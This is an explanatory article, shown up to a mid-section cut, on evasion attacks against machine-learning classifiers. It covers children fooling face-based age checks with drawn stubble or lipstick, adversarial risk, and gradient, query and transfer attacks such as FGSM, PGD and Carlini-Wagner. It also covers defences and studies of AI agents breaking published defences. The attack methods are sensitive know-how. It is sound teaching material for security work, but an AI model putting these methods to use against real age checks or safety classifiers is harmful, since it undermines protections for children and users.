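# Evasion attacks: how attackers exploit the brittle decision boundaries of AI models

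## What an evasion attack is and how it differs from an ordinary error

An evasion attack is a deliberate change to an input, meant to make a trained machine-learning model get it wrong. Spammers do this when they misspell words to get past a filter, and malware authors do it when they rearrange a program until a scanner lets it through. The attacker leaves the model untouched and exploits its brittleness, which means that small or irrelevant changes to an input can change its answer. Ordinary errors happen without an attacker, though brittleness can cause them too.

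### A classifier and its boundary

A classifier is a model that assigns an input to one of several classes. Most classifiers compute a number first and turn it into a class afterwards. Take the age checks that online platforms run on a selfie. Let $x$ stand for the photograph and $f(x)$ for the age, in years, that the model estimates from it. The check compares the estimate with a threshold, which Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Face Age Verification Vulnerabilities Under Simple Appearance Manipulations*, set at 13, the minimum age on Instagram and Facebook:

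$$h(x) = 1 \text{ if } f(x) \ge 13, \qquad h(x) = 0 \text{ if } f(x) < 13.$$

Class 1 means "old enough" and class 0 means "underage". The decision boundary is the set of inputs where the answer changes from one class to the other, here the photographs that score exactly 13. The boundary comes from training, so its position depends on whatever happened to predict age in the training photographs.

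Facial hair predicts age rather well, so a model can learn to raise its estimate when a face has it. But a child can draw facial hair on with a marker. If the model estimates a plain-faced eleven-year-old's age at 11.5, stubble has to add only a year and a half to bring the estimate to 13. Sarridis and his co-authors tested such changes by pasting digital stubble, moustaches, eye makeup and lipstick onto photographs of children and running them through seven models. Averaged over the models and three collections of photographs, the models classified 87.9% of the plain faces correctly and 71.2% of the faces with stubble. MiVOLO, a specialised age estimator, reversed 61% of its correct answers on two of the collections, while LLaVA-1.6, a general image and text model, never reversed more than about 7%. The moustache had almost no effect on average and made MiVOLO slightly more accurate, which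 gives some idea of how irregular these decision boundaries are.

A change to the input flips the model's answer when it moves the score past the threshold. Some errors close to the threshold are unavoidable, and nobody would call a model brittle for misjudging a child a month short of 13. The boundary is brittle where an easy change that has no bearing on the truth moves an input across it from far away. For example, five of the seven models accepted one six-year-old as at least 13 once red lipstick was added to the picture.

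### Who picks the input

An accidental failure is an error on an input that nobody chose in order to cause it. In an evasion attack, someone chooses, builds or alters an input to cause the error, and that input is called an adversarial example. The distinction depends on how the input came about, not on its appearance. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) argue in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that an adversarial example matters because an adversary supplied it, and that it need not look unusual or be close to a benign original.

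Roblox, a gaming platform popular with children, made an age check compulsory for chat in January 2026, and within about a week the check had failed both by accident and under attack. Engadget's *Roblox's age verification system is reportedly a trainwreck* described an accidental failure, in which the check reportedly placed an 18-year-old in the 13-to-15 band, and an evasion attack, in which a boy drew wrinkles and stubble on his face and was classified as 21 or older. Roblox's safety chief replied that expecting a flawless system overnight ignored the scale of the job.

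How often a marker pen can fool an age check outside the laboratory is disputed. AVPA, the trade body for age-check companies, points out in its *Response to Internet Matters report* that the drawn-on facial hair in one British report came only from focus groups, and it blames poor deployments where the trick succeeds. The tests with digital overlays were also limited, because they covered only the part of the system that reads the photograph. Biometric Update's *Basic visual manipulations can fool some FAE, but there’s a solution* quotes the researchers' caveat that other signals in a full system might make up for a wrong visual estimate.

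Other writers make a similar distinction. *SoK* (2021), a survey of machine-learning governance, separates accidental failures from adversary-induced ones. In *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (2019), Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues catalogue intentional and unintentional failures together, which few others had done. They define an unintentional failure as a "formally correct but completely unsafe outcome", which suits a robot that reaches its goal by a harmful route but does not fit classifiers well. Their list includes blurry and noisy images, yet a classifier that mislabels a blurry photograph has produced nothing formally correct.

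### Ordinary risk and adversarial risk

Two averages put the difference into numbers. The ordinary risk of a classifier $h$ is its expected error on inputs as they come:

$$R(h) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\ell(h(x), y)\big].$$

$D$ is the distribution of cases that the model meets, and $(x,y)\sim D$ means that an input $x$ and its correct class $y$ are drawn at random from it. The loss $\ell$ measures how bad the answer $h(x)$ is when the correct class is $y$. In the simplest version, it is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all such draws. With the 0-or-1 loss, $R$ is the error rate, which a tester can estimate by counting mistakes on examples held back from training. Safety engineers use the same quantity. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) defines a model's probability of failure as the share of wrong answers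 over an endless sequence of random inputs.

Adversarial risk puts an attacker inside the average:

$$R_{\text{adv}}(h) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{x' \in A(x)} \ell(h(x'), y)\Big].$$

$A(x)$ is the set of altered versions of $x$ that the attacker may produce, $x'$ is one of them, and the maximum is the loss on the most damaging one. The correct class $y$ stays the same, because stubble does not change a person's age. The starting input is still random, and the attacker can only alter it. With the 0-or-1 loss, $1 - R_{\text{adv}}$ is the robust accuracy, the share of inputs that the model still gets right when an attacker may alter each within the stated limit.

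Researchers who work on images mostly define $A(x)$ as every image within some small distance $\varepsilon$ of the original, as Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues do in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018). *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) writes the altered image as $x + \delta$, where the added pattern $\delta$ is drawn from a permitted set, and calls the ordinary kind of risk "natural risk". *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* (2022) states that there is no universally accepted definition of adversarial risk, though much of the disagreement is technical.

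Since the attacker may also leave $x$ alone, adversarial risk is never lower than ordinary risk. It can be much higher, because a model that almost never errs on natural inputs could still err on an altered version of each one that the attacker is allowed to make. In the age checks, MiVOLO misjudged 19.6% of the plain underage faces in one collection and 68.7% of the same faces with stubble. If a child may choose any of the four disguises or none, the adversarial risk on those faces is at least 68.7%, and it is higher if lipstick fools the model on any face where stubble doesn't.

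Nearly every published error rate under attack is a lower bound, because testers usually can't compute the maximum. They run a particular attack and report the errors it finds, and a better attack may find more. For example, a defended image classifier kept 75% accuracy under the attack in its original evaluation, but 0% when Uesato and colleagues re-tested it with a stronger attack.

### One error in ten thousand

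A model that errs on 1 input in 10,000 is very good for most purposes. A person who submits one input a day would wait about 27 years, on average, to see an error.

Now let an attacker submit inputs freely and see the answers. The chance that a single try fails to turn up an error is $0.9999$, so the chance of finding at least one error in 10,000 independent tries is

$$1 - 0.9999^{10{,}000} \approx 0.63.$$

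If a model gets one input in 10,000 wrong, an attacker who tries 30,000 independent inputs has a 95% chance of finding at least one error. A script that makes ten tries a second gets through the first 10,000 in about 17 minutes. Once an input works, the attacker can send it again. If the model is fixed and always gives the same answer to the same input, it will get that input wrong every time.

Gilmer and colleagues call the crudest form of this a "test set attack", in which the attacker alters nothing and hopes the model will get an ordinary input wrong. The calculation above overstates the attacker's chances in some ways. It counts every error as useful, but a child trying to pass as an adult gains nothing from a model that mistakes adults for children. It also assumes that failed tries carry no penalty. If a platform bans an account after ten tries, an attacker searching blindly has about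 a 0.1% chance of success per account, and the ban helps the defender far more than halving the error rate would.

But blind search is close to the worst method. Gilmer and his co-authors tested a model for reading handwritten digits that had what was then the best defence of its kind. They drew a line at a random angle across each image and needed a median of 6 queries to find an error. An attacker who knows the model's parameters can do better still by calculating which way to change each pixel's value.

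An average error rate does not limit what an attacker can do with a particular error. If a model handles a million inputs a day, it might make its expected 100 mistakes, each affecting a different person. An attacker who submits one known failing input a thousand times raises that day's total to 1,100, eleven times the expected number, and the extra errors all involve the file or face the attacker cares about. The attacker can also save the input until it is needed or share it with others. *From Phreaking to Sneaking* (Nansen, Sandberg and colleagues, 2026) reports fifteen young Australians' accounts of how teenagers find weak points in age checks by trial and error and then share them.

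Accidental failures can also come in clusters. A distribution shift, meaning a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use, can suddenly push the error rate far above the tested figure. Even a new camera may cause this. $R$ describes only one distribution $D$, so it doesn't guarantee the error rate on another. Unlike an attack, though, a change of camera isn't aimed at the most damaging inputs, and repairing the model doesn't prompt a search for another weak spot.

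*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, which makes the test-set argument, presents two views on how much the number of errors matters. The main text holds that more mistakes should only make a classifier easier to attack. Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's five authors, dissents in a separate subsection. He argues that what matters for security is whether errors are easy to find, repeatable and shared between models, and that a vanishingly small set of errors can be all three. Goodfellow seems right about attackers who have a method for finding errors, while the majority view fits those who guess.

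If attackers supply a share $q$ of the inputs, both risks can be combined into one expected error, $(1-q)R + qR_{\text{adv}}$. Defences often raise $R$ while they lower $R_{\text{adv}}$, so they reduce the expected error only above some value of $q$. One defended image classifier that Gilmer and colleagues discuss beat the undefended model only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time. The value of $q$ can also change, since it rises when an attack starts to work.

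### What the attacker wants, knows and can change

Adversarial risk is undefined until someone specifies $A(x)$. Doing so is one purpose of a threat model, which states what an attacker wants, knows and can change.

The attacker may seek any wrong answer (an untargeted attack) or a particular one (a targeted attack). With only two classes, these goals are the same for any given input, because there is only one wrong answer.

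The main distinction in attacker knowledge is between white-box attacks, by someone who has the model's parameters, and black-box attacks, by someone who lacks them and can at most submit inputs and see answers. Definitions of "white-box" vary. Some authors require the attacker to know the training data too, while others require only knowledge of the algorithm. White-box attackers are rarer in practice, but testers simulate them to approach the worst case. A black-box attacker may see a score such as "estimated age 12.6" or only the verdict. The score is more useful because it shows whether the last change helped. An attacker who can't submit any inputs may still build the attack on a stand-in, called a surrogate model, and hope that it transfers to the real one.

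Capability is where laboratory work and real attacks differ most. Gilmer and colleagues list five sets of constraints:

- *Indistinguishable change.* The attacker receives a starting input and may alter it only in ways that no human could detect.
- *Content-preserving change.* The alteration can be obvious so long as the content survives. A pirate who streams a pay-per-view boxing match can crop the picture or re-film a television, since the audience will put up with it.
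- *Non-suspicious input.* Anything goes that looks ordinary to the people present, such as the disguise of a banned visitor who has to pass both a face-recognition camera and a guard.
- *Content-constrained input.* The attacker builds the input from scratch around a payload. Spam has to carry its advertisement, and malware has to run.
- *Unconstrained input.* A thief with a stolen phone can show its face-recognition lock whatever he likes.

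"Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research" (2018) found no compelling real case in which an attacker needed the altered input to be indistinguishable from the original, although well over fifty papers on defences had assumed a requirement close to this. Small changes are easy to measure and reveal a good deal about how models work, but they are a poor guide to what spammers will do.

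### Evasion among the attacks on AI

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST AI 100-2 E2025), classifies attacks by the type of system, the stage at which the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. It classifies evasion as an integrity violation against predictive AI at the deployment stage, in which the attacker forces the system to give an output that suits the attacker. Evasion is listed as NISTAML.022, and black-box evasion has a separate entry, NISTAML.025. The report traces adversarial examples for spam filters back to 2004, well before the image work that made the term famous.

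Poisoning happens earlier than evasion, when an attacker tampers with the training data or the model itself. Prompt injection exploits how an application combines untrusted text with its instructions to a generative model.

The taxonomy leaves out failures that need no adversary, such as plain inaccuracy. It covers the Roblox boy with the stubble but not the misjudged 18-year-old. That is reasonable for a security document, but an organisation that works only from such a list will miss its model's ordinary errors. Siva Kumar and colleagues stress that an evasion attacker breaks no access rule. The altered image arrives through the same channel as everybody else's, so a login screen does not stop it.

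### Cases that fit badly

An evasion attack differs from an ordinary error in intent. If a twelve-year-old passes a photo-based age check because she is wearing lipstick for a party, the failure is accidental, but if she put the lipstick on in order to pass, it is an evasion attack. The two photographs could match pixel for pixel, so no detector that sees only the photograph could tell the cases apart. They might be distinguishable from the logs, if those show repeated attempts or a run of near-misses.

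Someone who finds an error by accident and then exploits it can send the same input both times. The first use is an ordinary error. The second counts as evasion only if choosing a known failure, instead of whatever the person would otherwise have sent, is treated as the deliberate change. That reading seems sensible because the harm is the same, and it also covers the test set attack, where the attacker alters nothing.

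An evasion attack requires intent to cause an error, but not malice. Users of "Not Hotdog", a phone app that decides whether a picture contains a hot dog, fooled it for fun and posted the results, including a dachshund in a hot-dog costume. These were attacks, though harmless, because the users meant to cause the errors. If a car's camera mistakes a speed-limit sign printed on a pedestrian's T-shirt for a road sign, the error is accidental because the pedestrian didn't intend it, even though the input looks like something an attacker would design.

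Sometimes an attack succeeds even though the classifier makes no mistake. Another child passed the Roblox check by holding up a photograph of Kurt Cobain, according to Engadget. An age estimator that classifies Cobain as an adult is correct. The failure was in the part of the system that should have detected a photograph in place of a live face. Vassilev and colleagues still classify similar tricks as evasion. Their real-world examples include more than 80,000 attempts in late 2020 to fool the identity service ID.me, some with masks and some with pictures of other people.

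## Image classifiers attacked through their pixels

Researchers have studied evasion attacks most closely on image classifiers, because a digital image is a list of numbers and a computer can change each of them by any amount. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, or 3,072 values. Researchers usually scale the values to between 0 and 1 and let the attacker change each one by at most $\varepsilon$. A common limit is $\varepsilon = 8/255$, a change of eight brightness levels out of the 256 in an ordinary image file, which is hard to see. Few real attackers have to stay within such a limit, as Gilmer and colleagues pointed out, but it gives researchers the same problem to work on.

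Most of the experiments use one of three image datasets. MNIST contains small greyscale images of handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 contains 32-by-32-pixel colour images in ten classes, and ImageNet contains larger photographs in 1,000 classes.

### The discoveries of 2013

Two groups independently worked out in 2013 how to find damaging changes with calculus, as Vassilev and colleagues recount. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, began with the natural expectation that a good classifier gives the same answer when an image changes imperceptibly. They tested this by looking for the smallest change $r$ that would make a classifier $h$ assign an image $x$ to a wrong class $t$ of their choosing:

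$$\text{minimise } \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad h(x+r) = t, \quad x + r \in [0,1]^n.$$

Here $\|r\|_2$ is the straight-line length of the change, $n$ is the number of values, and the last condition keeps every value within the legal range. Nobody can solve this exactly for a large neural network, so Szegedy and his co-authors minimised a weighted sum of the size of the change and the model's loss for class $t$, a number that falls as the model comes closer to answering $t$. They adjusted the weight to get the smallest change that still worked.

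"Intriguing properties of neural networks" (2013) reported that, for every image and network tested, a small change to the pixels could make the network misclassify the image. AlexNet, then a leading image classifier, labelled a whole set of altered photographs as ostriches. The typical change to a pixel value was about 0.0065 on a scale of 0 to 1, less than two of the 256 brightness levels.

Random noise did far less damage than deliberately chosen changes. On handwritten digits, chosen changes with a typical size of about 0.06 per pixel reduced accuracy to 0%. Random noise more than fifteen times as strong made the digits hardly readable, but the classifier still got 51% of them right.

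The second group came from computer security. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first published in 2013) considered classifiers that compute a score and label an input malicious when the score is above zero. The attacker could change the input only up to a fixed limit, and tried to push the score as low as possible within it. Biggio's group reasoned that a defender could stop an input that only just crosses the boundary by moving the threshold slightly. Szegedy's group had instead looked for the smallest change that works, and most later attacks take one of these two approaches.

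Biggio and his co-authors altered a handwritten 3 so that a classifier labelled it a 7. They then attacked detectors of malicious PDF files, allowing the attacker only to add material. A linear detector almost always failed after 5 to 10 additions. Neural networks at first seemed much more robust, because their score hardly varied far from the boundary and the search stopped when it had no slope to follow. When the researchers added a term that pulled the file towards known harmless ones, the search resumed and the networks failed too. Anyone who had tried only the first attack would have overestimated the networks' robustness, and designers of defences later made this mistake many times.

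### The fast gradient sign method

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) replaced Szegedy's slow search with a single step, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM).

Let $L(\theta, x, y)$ be the loss of a model with parameters $\theta$ on an image $x$ whose correct class is $y$. The loss is smooth and rises as the model gives less probability to $y$. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ contains a slope $g_i$ for each pixel value $i$, which is the rate at which the loss rises as that value rises. Training uses the same calculation, but it adjusts the parameters to lower the loss, while the attacker adjusts the image to raise it.

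For a small change $\eta$, the loss is close to a straight-line approximation:

$$L(\theta, x+\eta, y) \approx L(\theta, x, y) + \sum_i g_i\,\eta_i.$$

The attacker wants the sum to be as large as possible while no $\eta_i$ exceeds $\varepsilon$ in either direction. Each term depends on one pixel value only, so the attacker can maximise them separately. Where the slope is positive, the best choice is $\eta_i = +\varepsilon$, and where it is negative, the best choice is $-\varepsilon$. This gives

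$$x' = x + \varepsilon \,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)),$$

and the loss rises by about $\varepsilon \sum_i |g_i|$. The steepness of a slope affects how much the attacker gains from that value, but not how far to move it, because the limit applies to each value separately.

The method is exact for a linear classifier with two classes. One such classifier, which distinguished 3s from 7s, had an error rate of 1.6% on ordinary digits and 99% on attacked ones at $\varepsilon = 0.25$. This limit allows large changes to the pixels, though people can still read the digits. At the same limit, a neural network misclassified 89.4% of the attacked digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in those wrong answers.

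### A linear example with 3,072 values

Many tiny changes can add up. In a simple example, a classifier multiplies each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image by a weight of either $+0.01$ or $-0.01$, sums the results and compares the total with a threshold. The attacker may move each value by $8/255 \approx 0.0314$.

An attacker who knows the weights raises every value that has a positive weight and lowers every value that has a negative one. All 3,072 contributions then push the score the same way:

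$$3{,}072 \times 0.01 \times \tfrac{8}{255} \approx 0.96.$$

Now suppose that a coin toss decides whether each value goes up or down. Every value moves exactly as far as before, but most of the contributions cancel. The total averages zero, with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{3{,}072} \times 0.01 \times \tfrac{8}{255} \approx 0.017.$$

The chosen change is $\sqrt{3{,}072} \approx 55$ times as effective as a typical random one. If an image scores 0.1 above the threshold, random signs will carry it across about once in 200 million tries. The attacker needs far less than the full eight levels, because moving every value by one brightness level in the right direction shifts the score by 0.12.

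The ratio grows with the square root of the number of values, so it would be about 518 for the 299-by-299 colour images that one common ImageNet classifier takes. Equal weights are the best case for the attacker, and real weights vary, which makes the ratio smaller. Neural networks also aren't linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that they behave linearly enough over short distances for the same arithmetic to apply.

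The arithmetic also suggests that training on noisy images is a poor defence, since random noise almost never points in a damaging direction. Goodfellow and his co-authors tested two kinds of noise in training. Their network's error rate under FGSM was 86.2% with one and 90.4% with the other, compared with 89.4% without noise.

### Projected gradient descent

FGSM trusts the slopes at the original image all the way to the edge of the permitted range. In a neural network the slopes change along the way. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and recalculates the slopes after each one. The version that became standard comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*:

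1. Start from a random point within $\varepsilon$ of the original image $x$.
2. Calculate the gradient of the loss at the current image.
3. Move every value by a small amount $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Return any value that has gone beyond the limit to the limit, and keep every value between 0 and 1.
5. Repeat from step 2 for a set number of steps.

In symbols, with $x^t$ for the image after $t$ steps,

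$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\big(x^t + \alpha \,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big).$$

$S$ is the set of permitted changes and $\Pi_{x+S}$ is the projection in step 4. Suppose a pixel's original brightness is 100, the limit is 8 levels and each step is 2, so the pixel may range from 92 to 108. If the random start puts it at 105 and the slope is positive, it moves to 107, then to 109, and the projection brings it back to 108. If the slope later turns negative, the value can come down again.

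*Evasion Attacks* (Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer, 2026), a small classroom study, compared one-step FGSM with 20-step PGD on a digit classifier that was 98.63% accurate on ordinary images. With a perturbation limit of 0.15, accuracy fell to 60.20% under FGSM and 32.47% under PGD. At 0.02, the two attacks were almost equally weak, leaving accuracy at 97.67% and 97.58%, because the straight-line approximation is good over such a short distance. At 0.30, accuracy fell to 1.72% under FGSM and 0.41% under PGD.

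PGD can stop at a point that is bad for the model but not the worst within the limit. Mądry and his co-authors checked for this by running it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The runs ended at many different places, but their final losses were very similar. The researchers conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, though they conceded that isolated worse points might exist.

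### The smallest change that works

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, returned to Szegedy's question of how small a successful change can be. Their attack solves

$$\text{minimise } \|\delta\|_p + c \cdot f(x+\delta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad x+\delta \in [0,1]^n.$$

The first term is the size of the change $\delta$. They built three versions of the attack, for three measures of size: the number of pixels changed ($L_0$), the straight-line length ($L_2$) and the largest change to any single value ($L_\infty$, the measure behind the 8/255 limit). The second term penalises images that the model does not yet assign to the target class $t$:

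$$f(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i \ne t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\; -\kappa\Big).$$

$Z(x')_i$ is the network's raw score for class $i$, before it converts the scores into probabilities. With $\kappa = 0$, the penalty is zero as soon as $t$ has the highest score. A larger $\kappa$ makes the search continue until $t$ leads by $\kappa$.

The attack rarely succeeds if the constant $c$ is too small, but too large a value changes the image more than necessary, so the attack looks for the smallest value that works. In one set of tests, Carlini and Wagner tried 20 values of $c$ for each image and took 10,000 optimisation steps with each value, whereas FGSM takes one step in total.

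Using the raw scores mattered. Carlini and Wagner compared seven penalties, and the best needed about a third as much change to the image as the worst. One poor penalty, based on probabilities, had an average slope of about one millionth near the original image and about one half near the adversarial example, so no single value of $c$ suits both. In one extreme case on ImageNet, their attack succeeded by changing only the last binary digit of each pixel value, a change nobody can see.

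### Attacks without the parameters

All of these attacks need the gradient, and calculating it directly takes the model's parameters. A black-box attacker who can submit images and see the model's confidence can estimate it instead. The slope for one pixel value is roughly

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i} \approx \frac{L(x + h e_i) - L(x - h e_i)}{2h},$$

where $h$ is a small number and $e_i$ is a change to value $i$ alone. This takes two queries for each value, so one gradient for a CIFAR-10 image costs 6,144 queries and 20 steps of PGD cost more than 120,000. Attackers can cut the cost by changing many values at once in random patterns and averaging the results. The estimate is rough, but an attack that uses only the signs can tolerate a good many mistakes. Vassilev and colleagues put the cost of recent query attacks at typically fewer than 1,000 queries.

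Some attacks that use the model's confidence scores don't estimate a gradient. *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities* (Morimoto, Morita and Ono, 2026) describes one called LocalSearch. It makes several copies of the image, changes a few pixels in each, keeps the copy with the lowest predicted probability for the original class, and repeats until the predicted class changes.

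If the model returns only a label, the attacker has no score to guide the search. The Boundary Attack works without one. It starts from an image that the model already misclassifies and moves towards the original image in small random steps, rejecting any step that makes the model's answer correct again. It therefore follows the decision boundary to a point near the original.

HopSkipJump uses fewer queries by estimating which direction leads across the decision boundary. It submits many slightly altered copies of an image on the boundary and notes which ones the model misclassifies. The average of the alterations in those copies points away from the correct class. The attack moves the image in that direction, then uses a binary search between the result and the original image to find a boundary point closer to the original.

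A transfer attack leaves no trail of repeated queries in a platform's logs, because the attacker does all the searching on a surrogate model. Szegedy and colleagues found in their first experiments that such attacks can work. They altered images of digits until one small network got all of them wrong, then gave the same images to another network with fewer units, which misclassified 20.3% of them. Stronger random noise caused it no errors. When they tested the first network on images altered to defeat the second, the rate was 6.6%. They also found that many adversarial examples still worked on a network trained on entirely separate images.

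The surrogate can be simple. Biggio and colleagues trained theirs on 100 files, a fifth as many as the target was trained on, and used the target's outputs as labels. Their attacks on the PDF detectors succeeded only slightly less often than attacks with full knowledge of the target.

The usual explanation of transfer is that models trained for the same task learn similar boundaries. An image that crosses one boundary then has a fair chance of crossing another, and a better chance if it goes well past the first. Several papers that Vassilev and colleagues review support this explanation, having found that the boundaries of different models intersect. Another paper in their review found that the success of a transfer attack depends mainly on how vulnerable the target is to begin with and how complex the surrogate is. Carlini and Wagner raised $\kappa$ to push images further past the boundary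 of an undefended network, and the resulting high-confidence errors transferred to a defended one.

### Adversarial training

The most direct defence is adversarial training, in which the developer attacks the model during training and teaches it the correct answers for the attacked images. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

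The attacker tries to solve the inner maximization, and the developer tries to solve the outer minimization. The quantity the developer minimizes is adversarial risk, with a smooth loss replacing the error count. At each training step, the developer runs PGD on a batch of images to approximate the maximum, then adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss on the perturbed images. A classical theorem shows that this adjustment lowers the worst-case loss if the function is smooth and the maximum is exact. Neither condition quite holds for a neural network, but the loss still fell steadily in the paper's experiments.

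The attack used in training has to be strong. When Mądry and his co-authors trained with FGSM at large limits, the networks learned to handle the narrow set of images that FGSM produces but had no resistance to PGD. The network also has to be large, because its boundary must separate the small boxes of permitted changes around the images, not just the images themselves. Small networks trained against PGD assigned every image to the same class.

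On CIFAR-10 with a limit of 8/255, their large network performed as follows:

| Attack on the adversarially trained network | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 87.3% |
| FGSM, with the network's own parameters | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps, with the network's own parameters | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps, with the network's own parameters | 45.8% |
| PGD, 7 steps, built on a separately trained copy | 64.2% |
| PGD, 7 steps, built on an ordinarily trained copy | 86.0% |

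In the last two rows, attacks transferred from a surrogate trained in the same way as the target do serious damage, while those from an ordinary surrogate do almost none. Mądry and colleagues also found that as networks grew larger, the gradients of surrogate and target became less alike and transfer weakened. Both results are consistent with the explanation that attacks transfer because models have similar boundaries, though they don't prove it.

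Adversarial training can reduce accuracy on ordinary images. It raised the same kind of network's error rate on them from 4.8% with normal training to 12.7%. If the normally trained network gets every attacked image wrong, adversarial training reduces total errors only when attackers supply more than about 15% of the images. On MNIST, however, Goodfellow and colleagues found that training on FGSM images slightly reduced the ordinary error rate, from 0.94% to 0.84%.

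Adversarial training also takes more computation than standard training. With seven steps of PGD, each training step takes roughly eight times as much work, because it requires seven gradient calculations before the one that updates the parameters.

### Defences that fell to later attacks

Many other defences seemed to work better than adversarial training, or to need less computation, until researchers tested them with more thorough attacks. One popular early defence was defensive distillation, in which the developer trains one network, then trains a second on the first one's probabilities instead of the original labels. In early tests, this cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner's later attacks succeeded on 100% of the images they tried.

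They designed their attack to work around whatever had stopped the earlier ones. Researchers call this an adaptive attack, and it is a much harder test of a new defence than a standard attack. In a classroom experiment, for example, Hummel and colleagues rounded each attacked image to 16 grey levels before classifying it, and accuracy under PGD rose from 32.47% to 46.56%. But they had calculated the attack without taking the rounding into account. An attacker who knew about the rounding would include it, so 46.56% is an upper limit on what the defence can do.

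PGD needs a slope to follow, and rounding has a slope of zero almost everywhere. A common solution is to round the image as usual when calculating the answer, but ignore the rounding when calculating the gradient. The resulting gradient is wrong but usually close enough to be useful. Many defences included a step like rounding, often by accident, that hid the gradient without removing the errors.

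*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) broke eight defences, according to Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) in *AutoAdvExBench*. They also list reviews that broke ten defences in 2017, thirteen in 2020 and nine in 2022. They count more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analysis has shown to be ineffective, and add that breaking a single defence is no longer considered a research contribution.

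Once an attacker understands a defence, breaking it usually takes little effort. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) notes that simple algorithms such as PGD, which need little computation, broke image defences far more reliably than any human could by hand, and that the best method was usually for a person to write code suited to the defence and run it. *Auto-ART* (2026), a synthesis of the literature, found that stronger attacks and stricter tests still consistently show that systems are less robust than their developers first reported.

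### Certified defences

A certified defence provides a mathematical proof that no permitted change to a given image can alter the classifier's answer. Formal verification, which analyses the network's calculations directly, can provide such a proof, but it requires far more computation as networks grow.

Randomised smoothing scales better. The defender makes many copies of the image, adds random noise to each, classifies them all and takes the most common answer. A small change to the original image can shift the vote only slightly, so a large majority is safe. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ and the winning class has a probability of at least $p$, no change of length less than

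$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the result, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With $\sigma = 0.25$ and $p = 0.99$, the guaranteed length is about 0.58.

The guarantee holds against every attack, including those not yet invented, but only for small changes to the image. An attacker who changes each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 moves the image a distance of $\sqrt{3{,}072} \times 8/255 \approx 1.74$, three times the guaranteed distance. Adding more noise extends the guarantee but makes the images harder to classify. Vassilev and colleagues list reduced accuracy as a limitation of both smoothing and adversarial training.

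### Leaderboards and AI agents

To make results comparable, RobustBench ranks defended models by their robust accuracy under AutoAttack, a fixed combination of attacks. Its CIFAR-10 table uses the limit of 8/255. Robust accuracy has improved slowly since Mądry's 45.8%. In 2024 a network by Bartoldson and colleagues reached about 74% at that limit, and a method called MeanSparse raised the figure to about 75%. Even the best model fails on about one image in four when an attacker may alter every image. On ImageNet, where the usual limit is 4/255, MeanSparse reached about 62%. AutoAttack doesn't adapt to each defence, so the true figures may be lower.

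Writing an adaptive attack used to take an expert, but AI agents can now do part of the work. Carlini and his co-authors collected 51 working implementations of published image defences and 24 simplified ones from a self-study course. They gave language models the code and asked them to break each defence by cutting its accuracy to less than half of the normal level. The agent first got the defended model running, then made its calculations differentiable to get a usable gradient, tried FGSM, and extended that to an iterative attack like PGD.

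Most of the failures came early. The best agent in the first version of the study got 31 of the 51 published defences running, made 22 differentiable and broke 11. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the programming library TensorFlow, because the agents kept calling functions that didn't exist in it. Their survival is therefore not evidence that they are robust. The attacks cost about $0.51 to $3.74 per defence, depending on the model.

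Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), in the conference version of the same study, reported better results with newer models. Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the published defences, compared with 13% for the older Claude Sonnet 3.5, although the two were almost level on the simplified ones (79% and 75%). A combination of agents broke 37% of the published defences and 87% of the simplified ones. The models tested date from mid-2025 or earlier, and today's agents are much better at working with unfamiliar code. Agents have also begun to devise new attack methods. In *Claudini*, by Panfilov, Romov and colleagues, an agent improved existing attack algorithms through repeated experiments. The new algorithms clearly outperformed the old ones, though the targets were language models, not image classifiers.

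## The same image classifiers under noise, new data and attack

Image classifiers also lose accuracy when nobody is attacking them, on images with camera noise, blur or fog and even on a new set of ordinary photographs. Different researchers long studied these accidental failures and adversarial examples separately, but several groups have now tested the same models on both. Their results suggest that the two kinds of failure share part of their cause. But a model's score on one test only weakly predicts its score on the other, and training that reduces one kind of error can leave the other unchanged or make it worse.

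### From errors in noise to the nearest error

*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) examines whether adversarial examples lie closer to ordinary images than one would expect from the same classifiers' error rates on noisy images.

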